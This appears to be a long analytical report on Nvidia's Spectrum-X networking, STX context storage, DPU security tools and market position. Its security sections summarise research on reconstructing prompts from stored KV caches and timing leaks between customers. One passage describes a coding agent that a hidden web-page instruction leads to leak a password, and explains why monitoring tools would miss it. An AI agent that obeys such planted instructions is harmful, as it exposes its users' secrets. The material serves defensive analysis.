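Khashab and colleagues tested a harsher case on a four-plane cluster by cutting the uplinks of two switches to a quarter and adding background traffic. Bandwidth from one group of servers to the others fell from 94.5 to 47.3 gigabytes per second with a single sending rate for all planes, but only to 93.7 with a separate rate for each plane. The adapter needs about 335 microseconds to adjust, so messages below four megabytes finished too soon to benefit and got as little as 75% of their normal bandwidth.

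When a server's link to one plane fails, packets in transit are lost. In Nvidia's test, the transfer stopped, then resumed in under 3 milliseconds at 75% of its original speed on the three remaining planes. With eight planes, it should resume at 87.5%. Nvidia compares the recovery time with 1.08 seconds for a system in which the collective library moves traffic between planes.

ServeTheHome's report from Hot Chips, where Nvidia presented the design, however, lists 2.68 milliseconds for detection and 100 milliseconds for recovery. The difference could matter because in Nvidia's simulation of 256,000 GPUs with very frequent link failures, the slowest collectives took 20% longer if adapters adjusted within 10 milliseconds, 53% longer at 100 milliseconds, and 260% longer at 300.

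Failures have done less damage in production. During a training job on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty transceiver briefly disconnected one plane for each of three active servers. The job lost about 25% of its throughput for a minute and then recovered fully, even though OpenAI's transport can take a few seconds to move all its traffic off a failed link. Araujo and colleagues also point out that all of an adapter's links may pass through one transceiver, in which case the server loses every plane if that transceiver fails.

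### The claims: 95%, 1.6x and 1.45x

Nvidia says Spectrum-X sustains 95% of the available bandwidth in clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age* says standard Ethernet "would deliver only ~60% throughput" because of collisions. The wording suggests that Nvidia estimated the 60% rather than measuring it on a second cluster of that size, and the figure is close to the 64% in the example with 32 flows. Nvidia hasn't published the traffic pattern or test length behind the 95%.

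The best published measurement comes from a test on 64 Hopper servers. Khashab and colleagues forced all traffic through the upper switches, and 99% of GPU pairs achieved at least 377 gigabits per second. That is 94% of the nominal 400 gigabits, but they describe it as 98% of the theoretical line rate, which presumably allows for packet headers. On ordinary Ethernet, the median pair got 300 gigabits per second and the worst got 25.

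The 1.6x claim goes back to Nvidia's first Spectrum-X system, a supercomputer called Israel-1, in 2023. The company now uses the same number for Spectrum-6, two switch generations later. It happens to equal 95% divided by 60%. The paper's own comparisons give a wide range:

| Test | Spectrum-X | Ordinary Ethernet | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-all exchange, alone | 49.3 GB/s | 43 GB/s | 1.15 times |
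| All-to-all exchange beside another job | nearly unchanged | about 80% lower | about 5 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 training on 16 servers, alone | 667 ms per step | 735 ms | 1.1 times |
| The same training with heavy traffic from 16 other servers | 668 ms | 1,180 ms | 1.8 times |

A company that runs one large job at a time might therefore finish training about 10% sooner, while a cloud provider with many customers could gain much more. Both gains are relative to a rather weak baseline, RoCE with ECMP and DCQCN, a combination that large operators have been moving away from. All of these tests also used older switches and adapters, so they don't measure Spectrum-6 or ConnectX-9.

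At Hot Chips, Nvidia claimed improvements of as much as 14 times for one all-reduce in training its Nemotron Ultra model, and 3.5 times for delivering tokens to experts. Single operations can improve that much when the baseline has a bad collision. These figures are a poor guide to the improvement in a whole training run, in which the GPUs also spend time computing.

The storage figure has the least support. Nvidia advertises up to 1.45 times the storage throughput of off-the-shelf Ethernet but does not describe the test. In 2025, Nvidia reported gains of up to 48% over standard RoCE. An Nvidia white paper describes storage tests on Israel-1 with BlueField-3 adapters. In conference slides, Nvidia (2025) also reported up to 55% for the GPFS file system.

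Those results concern general storage, and the 1.45x claim explicitly covers data from outside systems, not CMX. Context storage might also benefit, since its large reads can collide too. But a better network can't make the flash enclosures send data faster, and by the earlier estimates, the enclosures limit loading speed when all the GPU servers load at once.

### Results from outside Nvidia's own tests

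The largest published measurement used Nvidia's ConnectX-8 adapters and Spectrum-5 switches but a different transport. Araujo and colleagues had 42,000 GPUs exchange data with their neighbours and measured up to 92 gigabytes per second per adapter, 92% of the nominal speed. This result makes Nvidia's 95% figure plausible at large scale and shows that operators can come close to it without Nvidia's version of adaptive routing.

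The same researchers compared their transport with ordinary RoCE on 64 GPUs with AMD adapters. In a ring all-reduce, RoCE with one connection per transfer reached about half the possible throughput. Using sixteen connections closed much but not all of the gap. The size of any advantage over "standard Ethernet" therefore depends on whether the tester let RoCE use multiple connections, which is a common remedy.

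It may not matter much whether the switch or the adapter spreads the packets, unless links fail. *Load Balancing for AI Training Workloads* (McClure, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods in simulations of 128 servers. Spreading packets individually beat every method that kept larger units together. Switches and adapters did about equally well until links failed, after which adapters usually did better. Adapters can use returning packets to detect which complete paths work, while switches have to wait for new routing information.

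Commercial comparisons are less useful. Cisco has compared its switches with Nvidia's Ethernet and InfiniBand, but it took the Nvidia results from SemiAnalysis and doesn't know how those tests were run. SemiAnalysis considers standard Ethernet far behind Nvidia unless a company puts serious work into its own version. It says Oracle and Meta have done so and aren't far behind.

### The open alternatives

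Ultra Ethernet, a specification from an industry consortium, replaces RoCE with its own transport, which runs on existing Ethernet switches. The sending adapter changes a field in each packet's header, so that even a switch with plain ECMP sends successive packets over different paths. According to *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025), the transport tolerates lost packets instead of preventing them. A switch whose buffer is full can cut off a packet's contents and forward the header, so the receiver can immediately identify what is missing.

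The Ultra Ethernet Consortium published version 1.0.2 of its specification in January 2026, and BTW Media describes a later version that is 573 pages long. Many features are optional, so two products that follow the specification may not support the same ones. AMD, Broadcom, Nokia and Keysight have shown products or demonstrations, but there are no published results from a cluster as large as OpenAI's.

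OpenAI's cluster runs Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), which borrows from Ultra Ethernet but keeps more of RoCE. AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia helped develop MRC. OpenAI released it through the Open Compute Project in May (OpenAI, *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training*, 2026).

An MRC adapter typically prepares 128 to 256 paths for each connection and rotates through them. If a switch marks a packet as delayed, the adapter avoids that path for a while. If a packet disappears, the adapter stops using the path, resends only the missing packet and probes the path in the background until it works again. In OpenAI's version, each packet also carries a list of the switches it must pass through. The switches follow fixed tables and make no routing decisions. When one switch stopped forwarding packets during a job on 75,000 GPUs, throughput dipped but recovered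 before the switch had restarted.

Nvidia objects to this approach on technical grounds. Khashab and colleagues tested a scheme in which, as in MRC, one number selects both the plane and the path within it. With four all-to-all exchanges running at once on 32 servers, throughput varied between 55 and 80 gigabytes per second, while Spectrum-X reached about 92. These results don't conflict with the 92 gigabytes per second that MRC achieved on 42,000 GPUs, because that test used an easier pattern in which each GPU had only one partner. Testing both transports on the same hardware with the same collectives would settle the matter, and Nvidia's adapters can run both.

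Scheduled fabrics avoid collisions differently. The first switch holds data until the last switch signals that it can send, then cuts the data into small pieces and spreads them evenly across the network. The last switch puts the pieces back in order, so ordinary adapters work. Haim (2026) reports in *Ethernet beats InfiniBand in production. See the numbers* that a scheduled fabric outperformed InfiniBand, but Haim is a marketing director at DriveNets, which sells such a system. Araujo and colleagues object that switch-based designs that preserve packet order are proprietary and need matching switches throughout the network.

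| | Spectrum-X's own transport | MRC | Ultra Ethernet | Scheduled fabric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What spreads the packets | switches, and adapters between planes | adapters | adapters | switches |
| Full buffers | pause the sender | drop or trim packets | usually drop or trim packets | permission needed before sending |
| What restores the order | adapter | adapter | adapter | last switch |
| What must match | adapters and switches | adapters | adapters | switches |

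### What works with other companies' parts

Spectrum-X uses standard Ethernet and IP packets, and its pauses, congestion marks and routing messages follow published standards. Applications use the normal RDMA commands. Operators can run the open-source SONiC operating system on the switches and choose either MRC or Nvidia's own transport, Adaptive RDMA.

MRC works with adapters and switches from different suppliers. One of OpenAI's largest training clusters combines ConnectX-8 adapters with both Nvidia Spectrum-4 and Broadcom Tomahawk 5 switches. Other test clusters used AMD or Broadcom adapters, though always with Broadcom switches. However, *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (Sohan, Spada et al., 2026) specifies that MRC adapters can't exchange MRC traffic with ordinary RoCE adapters. MRC also supports only write operations, so storage software that uses RDMA reads would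 have to change.

Nvidia's own transport is more restrictive because it needs a Spectrum switch that chooses a path for each packet and a SuperNIC at the receiving end that accepts packets out of order. The unpublished congestion control and the balancing between planes also depend on Nvidia's adapters. An ordinary RoCE adapter can connect to a Spectrum switch, but the operator would have to keep its traffic on fixed paths, where large flows can collide. STX enclosures avoid this because they contain ConnectX-9 adapters. An older storage array on the same network may not get the faster transfers that Nvidia advertises until its owner replaces the adapters.

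## Security functions in the storage and network path

Spectrum-X can stop one customer's traffic from slowing another's, but it doesn't keep their data private. A CMX store in effect contains a transcript of its users' conversations, and every GPU server in the POD can reach it. An outsider might learn the contents of those conversations by reading the stored cache or by noticing that the service answers unusually fast.

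### Reading text from a stored cache

A model computes the keys and values in its cache from the text by a fixed procedure, so anyone with the same model can run candidate words through it and look for matching numbers. Luo, Shao and colleagues reconstructed users' prompts this way in *Shadow in the Cache* (2025). Their attack requires the model's weights and access to the stored cache, both of which a cloud provider has and an intruder might get. They report that operators usually encrypt the user's connection but almost always move and store the cache unencrypted, because encrypting gigabytes of it would add too much delay.

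KV-Cloak, proposed as a faster alternative, disguises the numbers with secret transformations and random shuffling. In November 2026, Yi, Cheng and colleagues recovered all the tokens in each protected block, though not their order, from 3,000 real prompts (*When Shuffling Fails*). A language model could then put the tokens into an order that preserved much of the meaning. The attacker must be able to read the storage and send requests that the system disguises with the same secrets. Yi and colleagues recommend proper encryption that also detects tampering, and their version still lets customers share public text.

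According to NAND Research's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, BlueField-4's encryption circuits keep up with the link without using the DPU's CPU cores, which weakens the argument that encryption is too slow. Nvidia's datasheet for the DPU lists AES-XTS for stored data and AES-GCM for data on the network. Unlike GCM, XTS hides the content but doesn't detect deliberate changes, so a stored cache needs a separate safeguard against tampering.

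Software still has to use the hardware capabilities described in the datasheet. MinIO, one of Nvidia's storage partners, has a KV cache store in which drive encryption is off by default, and operators can turn it on only when they set up the drives. The store sends cache data unencrypted over ordinary TCP connections. MinIO's software can't yet offload encryption to BlueField-3, the previous generation of DPU.

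### What a fast answer gives away

Encryption doesn't prevent leaks through timing, because the system decrypts a cache for any request that matches it. On the example server from earlier sections, loading 100,000 tokens takes 0.26 seconds and recomputing them takes 6.1 seconds. If all customers share one cache, someone who submits a document of that length can tell from the delay whether anyone else has submitted it recently. The basic scheme allows this because the cache key depends only on the tokens, not on who sent them, as *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains.

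An early proposal, in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024), was to share only prefixes above a minimum length, so that an attacker couldn't guess a prompt one token at a time. Luo and colleagues think storing prefixes in blocks already makes this impractical. With 16 tokens per block and a vocabulary of about 100,000, there are about 10⁸⁰ possible blocks. But this protects only text that the attacker knows nothing about. An attacker who wants to know which of a hundred contracts a rival is reviewing has only a hundred guesses to test.

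vLLM lets operators prevent this by using a different salt for each customer, so that identical text gets different cache keys. Shared storage can undo the protection, as Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*. They examined three programs that connect vLLM to a shared store, and none of them included the salt in the store's keys. In their test, an attacker on a different server used response times to identify which of 100 candidate prompts a "salted" customer had sent, with 93% accuracy. With ten candidates or fewer, the attacker was always right.

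Heavy load on the store hid the signal, and a faster connection made it clearer. CMX would therefore be an unusually good target if it had the same flaw, but Song and colleagues didn't test it. Nvidia's block manager accepts a salt. Nvidia promises "secure, isolated access" to the context store through the DPU in its CMX overview, but doesn't explain there how the cache keys separate customers.

The flaw can be fixed. A newer release of SGLang, another serving program, already keeps the cached data of customers with salts separate in shared storage. Song and colleagues' repair adds the customer and the exact model configuration to the key, and it changed the time to load a cache by at most 0.34 milliseconds. The repair also prevents errors that can occur without an attacker. In one test, accuracy fell from 94% to 64% when servers with differently fine-tuned versions of one model shared a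 store.

### The price of keeping customers apart

Customers with separate caches can't reuse each other's prefill, so some researchers have looked for a compromise. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) proposes sharing only text that a detector classifies as harmless, and reports up to 2.66 times the throughput of stricter isolation. *CachePrune* (2026) applies the idea to smaller pieces of text. Both rely on automatic detectors, which can miss private information.

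Another idea is to share all cached data and delay the fast answers so that they look slow. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) shows that this fails because a cache hit frees GPU time, so the requests waiting behind it also finish sooner, and an attacker can time those instead. In tests on a server running at up to half its capacity, with texts of at least 256 tokens, an attacker making a single attempt was at least 98 percentage points more likely to answer "cached" when the text was cached than when it wasn't. To cut this advantage to 10 points on an idle server, random delays had to average 9 to 16 times the time saved, which defeats the purpose of the cache.

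They also prove a general limit for customers within ordinary rate limits:

*average gain ≤ R × k × ε*

Here *R* is the range of the customer's possible waiting times, *k* is the number of other accounts that have sent the text, and *ε* is the attacker's permitted advantage. If waits vary by up to 10 seconds, four other accounts have sent the text, and the permitted advantage is one percentage point, sharing can save a customer at most 10 × 4 × 0.01 = 0.4 seconds on average. If no leakage is allowed, only the provider can benefit from sharing. Sun and Xiao therefore recommend a separate salt for each group of users who trust one another.

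Many CMX customers would lose few cache hits if caches were not shared between customers. In Chen and colleagues' coding sessions, only 0.4% of cache hits came from another session, and a company that searches its own documents can still share a cache among its employees. Commercial APIs already limit each cache to one organization, workspace or account. With "pod-wide" sharing, any server can still load a customer's cache, but only to serve that customer.

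### Three tools outside the tenant's operating system

On 31 May, Nvidia (2026) announced new and improved security software for STX. It consists of three tools that run on BlueField-4 processors:

| Tool | What it examines | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| DOCA Vault | requests to open, read or write files | allows or refuses each request |
| DOCA Argus | the server's main memory | reports running programs and suspicious activity |
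| DOCA Flow | network packets | allows, blocks or redirects traffic |

A tenant who rents a whole server usually controls its operating system, and so does an intruder who gains administrator rights. Either can switch off security software running on it. The DPU has its own processor, memory and operating system, and sits between the server and its network storage. It can therefore keep enforcing the operator's rules after an attacker has taken over the server.

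This arrangement protects the operator and the other tenants, but it doesn't protect a tenant from the operator, who is the attacker in Luo and colleagues' scenario. Argus needs permission to read all of a server's memory, so an intruder who took over the DPU might be able to read it too.

**Argus** first identifies the server's version of Linux, which determines where the system keeps its lists of programs, files and connections. It then copies selected parts of memory without using the server's CPU and applies rules to what it finds. According to Nvidia's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, it reports ordinary activity as events and suspected threats as alerts, which other companies' security software can analyse. One alert warns of a "reverse shell", a connection that lets a remote computer control the server. Others, listed in an earlier edition of the guide, warn of programs that weren't in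 the original software package.

Argus can report commands typed into the Bash shell and arguments passed to programs, which sometimes contain passwords or names, although Nvidia says Argus doesn't expose personal information. It supports only Linux, and Nvidia has tested it only with the KVM family of virtual machine software.

**Vault** relies on the DPU to present remote storage as a local device. The server uses a virtio-fs driver, while the real network file system is accessible only inside the BlueField, as Nvidia's *DOCA SNAP Virtio-fs Service Guide* describes. When a program requests access to a file, Vault uses information from Argus to identify the program, then checks whether it is allowed that type of access. For example, an operator could let a training job read a data set but not change it.

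**Flow** is a programming library that developers can use to build a firewall that filters connections by address and port. The firewall works on encrypted traffic because it doesn't need to read the contents. Security companies can build more detailed inspection on top of Flow.

None of the three tools prevents the timing leak by itself. If one serving program handles requests from many customers, all its cache reads come from the same authorized program, so Vault allows them all. The attacker sends only ordinary prompts and never runs a program on the server, so Argus detects nothing unusual. These tools can separate tenants who rent different servers, but customers who share a model service still need separate cache keys or separate copies of the serving program.

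### One policy for all of a tray's links

The DPU provides only 0.8 of a compute tray's 7.2 terabits per second of network capacity. The ConnectX-9 adapters provide the rest, 1.6 for each of the four GPUs. A firewall that ran only on the DPU's link would not cover the other 89%, which includes the links that carry KV cache between prefill and decode servers.

In BlueField Astra, the BlueField-4 DPU installs and updates the security rules and monitors the results, while the ConnectX-9 adapters apply the rules to passing traffic. This avoids the severe bottleneck that sending all the traffic through the DPU would create. According to Nvidia, a cloud provider can then use one policy to keep a tenant's traffic separate on every link, and the tenant's software can't disable that policy.

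Astra matters most to providers that rent out whole servers, because they can't trust the operating system to configure the adapters. But in the datasheet, Nvidia promises Astra only for "select" Rubin platforms. Astra extends network rules but not Vault's checks on files. The 800 gigabits per second that Nvidia advertises for file and network enforcement is the speed of the DPU's link, not of the whole tray.

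### "Up to 1,000x faster"

Nvidia claims that its software on STX detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than "existing agentless runtime solutions". Agentless tools monitor a computer without installing a security program, called an agent (not an AI agent), on it. In a technical article on the same tools, Nvidia describes the baseline as "software-only agentless approaches". Nvidia doesn't specify a product, a type of attack or a detection time in either place.

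Nvidia also made almost the same claim when it first introduced Argus, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on 28 April 2025, 13 months before Nvidia announced the security software for STX. At that time Argus ran on earlier BlueField processors, so the figure isn't evidence of what BlueField-4 adds.

Scanning frequency alone could explain the whole factor of 1,000. Argus scans memory repeatedly, with a delay that the operator sets. A tool that scans every 3.6 seconds checks 1,000 times as often as one that scans once an hour, even if both take equally long to recognize an attack. Nvidia also leaves conventional security programs that run on the server itself out of its comparison. These would probably be much harder to beat because they can react as soon as a program starts, although an intruder can disable them. Speed also doesn't measure how many attacks Argus misses or how many false alarms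 it raises.

### Files, objects and context memory

MinIO advertises Vault as a way to enforce security on object storage, where programs request each item by name through a web-style protocol, usually S3, instead of opening it as a file. Lockwood points out that Vault can't check S3 requests because it depends on virtio-fs, which handles only files. He helped design the STX security plan of his employer VAST, a MinIO competitor, but Nvidia's descriptions support him on this point. Nvidia describes Vault as a tool for file access only, although it says BlueField-4 can enforce rules for both files and objects.

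Argus and Flow don't depend on how a storage system organizes its data, so Lockwood goes too far in concluding that MinIO is incompatible with the security version of STX. MinIO would still need another tool to control access to individual objects.

Because of the same limit, it is unclear whether Vault can protect context memory in CMX, as Nvidia says it can. Nvidia's DOCA Memos software stores cache blocks under keys, not in files. Vault could more easily check VAST's version of CMX, which presents the cache as files, but it could separate customers only if their caches were in different files and different programs read them.

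### Access is not intent

Nvidia advertises Argus as giving "visibility into agent behavior". Argus can observe which programs run, which files they use and which computers they contact. It doesn't evaluate the model's reasoning or determine why an agent opened a file.

Vault, Flow, and Argus can all apply their rules correctly and still fail to stop a password from leaking. For example, a coding agent might be allowed to read a company's source code and upload changes to an outside repository. If a malicious instruction hidden in a web page causes the agent to include a password in its next upload, Vault allows the agent to read the file, Flow allows the connection, and Argus records a familiar program behaving as usual.

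Argus can also flag harmless agents because it relies on copies of the same software package behaving alike. That assumption suits a serving program that does the same job all day, but a coding agent writes and runs new programs, so an alert for every unfamiliar program could flag much of its normal work. Operators would have to loosen the rules for the servers where agents run their tools, which are also where an attack through an agent is most likely to show up.

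Access rules are more useful for limiting damage because they work the same way whether an agent is malicious, deceived or mistaken. If the coding agent has no permission to open the file with the password, it can't upload the password, whatever instructions the web page contains. The operator has to decide in advance which files each agent needs, which is hard for agents whose main appeal is that they choose their own next steps.

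## Who supplies the parts and how far Nvidia's control reaches

Vault, Argus and BlueField-4's encryption circuits are available only on processors that Nvidia sells. Most other parts of the two racks come from companies that compete with one another, and a buyer can swap many of those parts.

| Layer | Who makes it | Can a buyer replace it? | What the buyer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives | Kioxia, Micron, Samsung, Solidigm and others | yes | little, if speed and endurance match |
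| Storage processor | Nvidia | only by leaving STX for ordinary storage servers | Nvidia's security and data software on the storage side |
| Storage software | 12 partner companies, or the operator itself | yes | the vendor's features, and cached data that the GPUs can rebuild |
| Enclosure | AIC, QCT, Supermicro | yes | little, but all three build around BlueField-4 |
| Network adapter | Nvidia; AMD and Broadcom sell others | yes, if the buyer can redesign the server | Nvidia's own transport, its balancing between planes, and Astra |
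| Switch | Nvidia; rivals use Broadcom or Cisco chips | yes, in the networking racks | Nvidia's own transport, but not MRC |
| Optics | many suppliers of plug-in modules; one per stage for Nvidia's co-packaged version | plug-in yes, co-packaged no | a saving of about 40% in switch power, if the buyer stays with plug-in |
| Orchestration software | Nvidia (Dynamo, KVBM, NIXL); open alternatives such as LMCache | yes | ready-made links between routing, caching and CMX |
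| Rack design | Nvidia | yes, with engineering work | the copper spine, and power and cooling shared with the GPU racks |

Nvidia's own transport needs both Nvidia adapters and Nvidia switches, so a customer who replaces either one can't use it. MRC reduces this dependence, since OpenAI already runs Nvidia adapters with Broadcom switches. Every STX processor comes with ConnectX-9 networking, so a storage company that builds on STX also chooses its customers' network adapter.

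Context storage adds relatively few Nvidia processors. At Huang's 16 terabytes per GPU, a POD needs 25 to 50 STX servers. Patel and colleagues believe each server contains two storage processors, which would mean 50 to 100 per POD. The GPU servers already contain 288 BlueField-4 DPUs, so CMX would raise the total by 17% to 35%.

The DPUs matter more for Nvidia's position. A buyer of NVL72 racks already has the half of CMX that requests data, even if it never buys the storage. A rival lacks this advantage, although its storage can use the same DPU as an ordinary network adapter.

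### Who has installed what

In March, Nvidia named 12 storage companies that were designing products based on STX: Cloudian, DDN, Dell, Everpure, Hitachi Vantara, HPE, IBM, MinIO, NetApp, Nutanix, VAST Data and WEKA. It also named eight companies that planned to use STX for context memory: the French AI lab Mistral and seven companies that rent out computing power (CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN, Lambda, Nebius, Oracle and Vultr). Nvidia called these eight "early adopters" in the summary of its announcement, but in the body it described them as "planning to adopt" STX, which is accurate because the product was not yet on sale.

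Partners were to start selling STX systems in the second half of 2026, but with less than a month of that period left, none of the eight is known to be running one. When Nvidia (2026) reported its results on 26 August, it said that Vera Rubin racks were "running" at five cloud companies, the Groq rack was in "full production", and Spectrum-6 switches were "arriving". For STX, it mentioned only new security features. Quartr's *NVIDIA (NVDA) Q2 2027 earnings summary* (2026) lists STX among the company's new growth drivers, which suggests that Nvidia expects sales but doesn't show that any systems have been delivered.

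The evidence for Spectrum-6 is better. In July, Nvidia wrote that CoreWeave, Microsoft, Nebius, SpaceXAI and Tesla "will be among the first" to adopt the switches. *NVIDIA launches Spectrum-6 switch for AI factories* (Tarre, 2026) listed them as "early users", but only Nebius spoke of already having the switches, with Laurelle Roseman saying the company had "brought it in early". CoreWeave's Min Jun spoke of what the switches "will help us deliver", though CoreWeave has since described the racks it builds for them.

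By November, the NVL72 GPU racks were operating at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, according to Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*. Nvidia gave no count of racks shipped. The three lists overlap less than the idea of a single 40-rack system would suggest:

| Company | NVL72 GPU racks | Spectrum-6 switches | STX for context memory |
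|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius | operating | says it has brought them in | plans to adopt |
| CoreWeave | operating | among the first named | plans to adopt |
| Microsoft | operating | among the first named | not named |
| Oracle | operating | not named | plans to adopt |
| Google | operating | not named | not named |
| SpaceXAI, Tesla | not named | among the first named | not named |
| Crusoe, IREN, Lambda, Mistral, Vultr | not named | not named | plans to adopt |

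Only CoreWeave and Nebius appear in all three columns. A company missing from a list may still be a customer, because some buyers don't allow suppliers to name them. But if the largest cloud companies had agreed to put STX in their data centers, Nvidia would have had a strong reason to announce it.

Huang, who presented both racks, resigned in November over personal conduct. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, notes that the finance chief, Colette Kress, is now also interim chief executive and that the product plans through 2028 haven't changed. Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers, needed about a month to bring Vera Rubin into production, half the time the previous generation took. That speed is a benefit of buying parts that one company has designed and tested together, but it concerns the GPU systems, and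 nobody has separated out how much the network or the storage contributed.

### How much Nvidia earns from networking

Nvidia's networking sales roughly tripled in the year to April 2026, while its sales of computing hardware rose 77%.

| Quarter ending | Networking revenue | Share of Data Center revenue | Share of all revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | about $5.0 billion | 13% | 11% |
| July 2025 | $7.3 billion | 18% | 16% |
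| October 2025 | $8.2 billion | 16% | 14% |
| April 2026 | $14.8 billion | 20% | 18% |

The July figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia posts $46 billion revenue in another record quarter*. The October figure is the Data Center total minus the computing revenue in Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. The Fifth Person lists the $14.8 billion for April 2026, and gentic.news reports annual growth of 199% for that quarter, which implies about $5 billion a year earlier.

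Nvidia gave no separate networking figure in its August results announcement. It reported Data Center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, of which networking brought in about $21 billion if it kept its 20% share.

These totals cover much more than the SPX rack, including InfiniBand and the NVLink switches inside the GPU racks. Tom's Hardware attributed the growth in mid-2025 to GPU racks that depend on Ethernet, InfiniBand and NVLink. A customer that buys NVL72 racks therefore adds to Nvidia's networking revenue even if it connects them with Broadcom switches.

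Nvidia sold very few Ethernet switches for data centers in mid-2023. By the second quarter of 2025, it had about a quarter of the revenue in that market, according to the research firm IDC. Its total networking revenue has doubled since then, but its rivals have also been selling into the data center construction boom, so its share of the switch market may not have grown. A quarter of the market makes Nvidia one of the largest suppliers, though its position is much weaker than in GPUs.

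A cheaper rival network has to be nearly as fast to be worth buying. When Khashab and colleagues ran a training job alone, ordinary Ethernet wasted about 9% of the GPUs' time compared with Spectrum-X. Customers bought $60.4 billion of Nvidia's computing hardware in the quarter to April 2026, and 9% of that is about $5.4 billion, equal to 37% of what they spent on networking. A rival with ordinary Ethernet would therefore have to charge over a third less for the whole network to make up for the idle GPUs.

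That calculation assumes Nvidia's own test is accurate and uses a weak baseline. A rival whose network is as fast as Spectrum-X doesn't need to offer a discount, and OpenAI's results with MRC suggest that some rivals can match that speed. The calculation still explains how Nvidia can win switch orders without a contract that forces anyone to buy them.

### Which customers buy the whole system

Nvidia now divides its Data Center revenue between hyperscalers and a second group made up of smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises. Constellation Research's *Nvidia projects $432 billion annual revenue run rate on Q2 surge* (2026) quotes Huang as saying that customers in the second group "really need an entire factory platform built for them."

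| Quarter ending | Hyperscale | AI clouds, industrial and enterprise | Second group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $15.6 billion | $15.1 billion | 49% |
| October 2025 | $35.1 billion | $16.1 billion | 31% |
| April 2026 | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | 43% |
| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 45% |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 44% |

The first four rows come from Nvidia's quarterly revenue slides and the last from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

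All eight companies that plan to adopt STX, with the partial exception of Oracle, fit Huang's description better than the hyperscalers do. The two extra racks can extend Nvidia's influence most over these customers, because they have fewer engineers to design an alternative. Their share of revenue has recovered from 31% to 44% in a year, but it was higher still in 2024, so the table doesn't show a lasting shift towards complete systems. The two groups also aren't fully separate. Kress said in August that some of the second group's growth came from hyperscalers renting capacity at AI clouds.

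Nvidia has also invested in at least five of the eight: CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda, Mistral and Nebius. Their plans to adopt a new Nvidia product are weaker evidence of its merits than an unconnected company's plans would be.

### Flash: how much, and at what price

At 16 terabytes per GPU, every NVL72 rack calls for 1,152 terabytes of flash. In January 2026, analysts at the bank Citi multiplied this figure by their forecast of rack shipments:

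| Year | NVL72 racks | Flash for context memory | Share of world demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30,000 | 34.6 exabytes | 2.8% |
| 2027 | 100,000 | 115.2 exabytes | 9.3% |

The forecast assumes that every rack comes with the full amount of context memory. That looks too generous for 2026, because production shipments of the GPU racks began only in the second half of the year and no STX deliveries are known. If only customers outside the hyperscale group buy CMX in 2027, and they take 44% of the racks, in line with their share of revenue, context memory would need about 51 exabytes (51 million terabytes), or 4% of world demand.

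Hyperscalers that build their own context stores also need flash, so the effect on the flash market could be as large as Citi expected even if Nvidia's design sells poorly. If better compression cuts the cache needed per token to a seventh, an operator might buy fewer drives, or it might keep the same number and store conversations for longer, as DeepSeek does.

Flash became much more expensive in early 2026. In February, the market research firm TrendForce forecast that flash contract prices would rise by 55% to 60% in the first quarter, and that prices for ordinary memory chips would rise even faster. Main memory is one of the alternatives to CMX, so if its price rises faster than flash's, the case for moving paused conversations onto flash improves even though flash also costs more.

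A POD's 18,432 terabytes of storage would cost $3.7 million at an illustrative $200 per terabyte, or $3,200 per GPU. Each $100 increase in the price per terabyte adds $1.8 million. This money goes to drive makers such as Kioxia and Samsung. Nvidia earns money from the processors, adapters and switches around the drives, so higher drive prices make a context store more expensive without raising Nvidia's revenue.

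Nvidia has a strong position in the memory supply chain as a whole. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter to July, an increase Kress attributed mainly to memory, and reached $390 billion by October. Cost of sales in the October quarter was about $29 billion, so at that rate the commitments cover more than three years of production. Kerravala thinks Nvidia's supply chain, systems and software protect it from competitors more than its chips do.

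Kress didn't say how much of the memory is flash. The companies that build STX servers may have to find their own drives, in which case Nvidia's commitments wouldn't help them. Nvidia's advantage is clearer for HBM and main memory, because a rival with an equally good rack design would still have to obtain scarce memory, and Nvidia has reserved part of the supply for years ahead.

### How the racks could extend Nvidia's control

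The STX reference design fixes how many drives, processors and switches go into a cluster. Storage companies used to make those choices themselves, and their products differed partly in hardware. With STX, competing companies sell different software on much the same machine, and Nvidia supplies its most complex chips whichever company wins the order.

Partners also have to follow Nvidia's design changes. AIC had already committed to an enclosure with the Grace processor when Nvidia switched its storage design to Vera in March. Nvidia plans new hardware generations for 2027 and 2028. A storage array normally stays in service longer than the time between generations, so partners may have to redesign their products before customers have finished paying for the previous ones.

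Nvidia's software can give one partner an advantage over another, even if Nvidia doesn't intend it. Vault, for example, suits VAST's file interface but not MinIO's object storage. If Nvidia adds a feature to DOCA Memos that its file-based partners can't use, those partners have to wait for an equivalent or write one.

Nvidia's Dynamo software also routes each conversation. If Dynamo can't properly detect what a storage company's product has cached, that product will lose cache hits, however fast its drives are. Nvidia can put such a product at a disadvantage without blocking it, by developing the connection to Nvidia's own platform first, as any company would.

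Financing may tie smaller cloud companies to Nvidia more closely than any of this. Kress said in August that Nvidia had signed data center leases of about fifteen years, which it expects to pass on to other companies. It looks for sites where demand can support "multiple generations of Nvidia compute". Nvidia also announced plans with six financial firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, subject to final agreements. A cloud company that gets its data center and loans through Nvidia is unlikely to fill the site with another supplier's racks.

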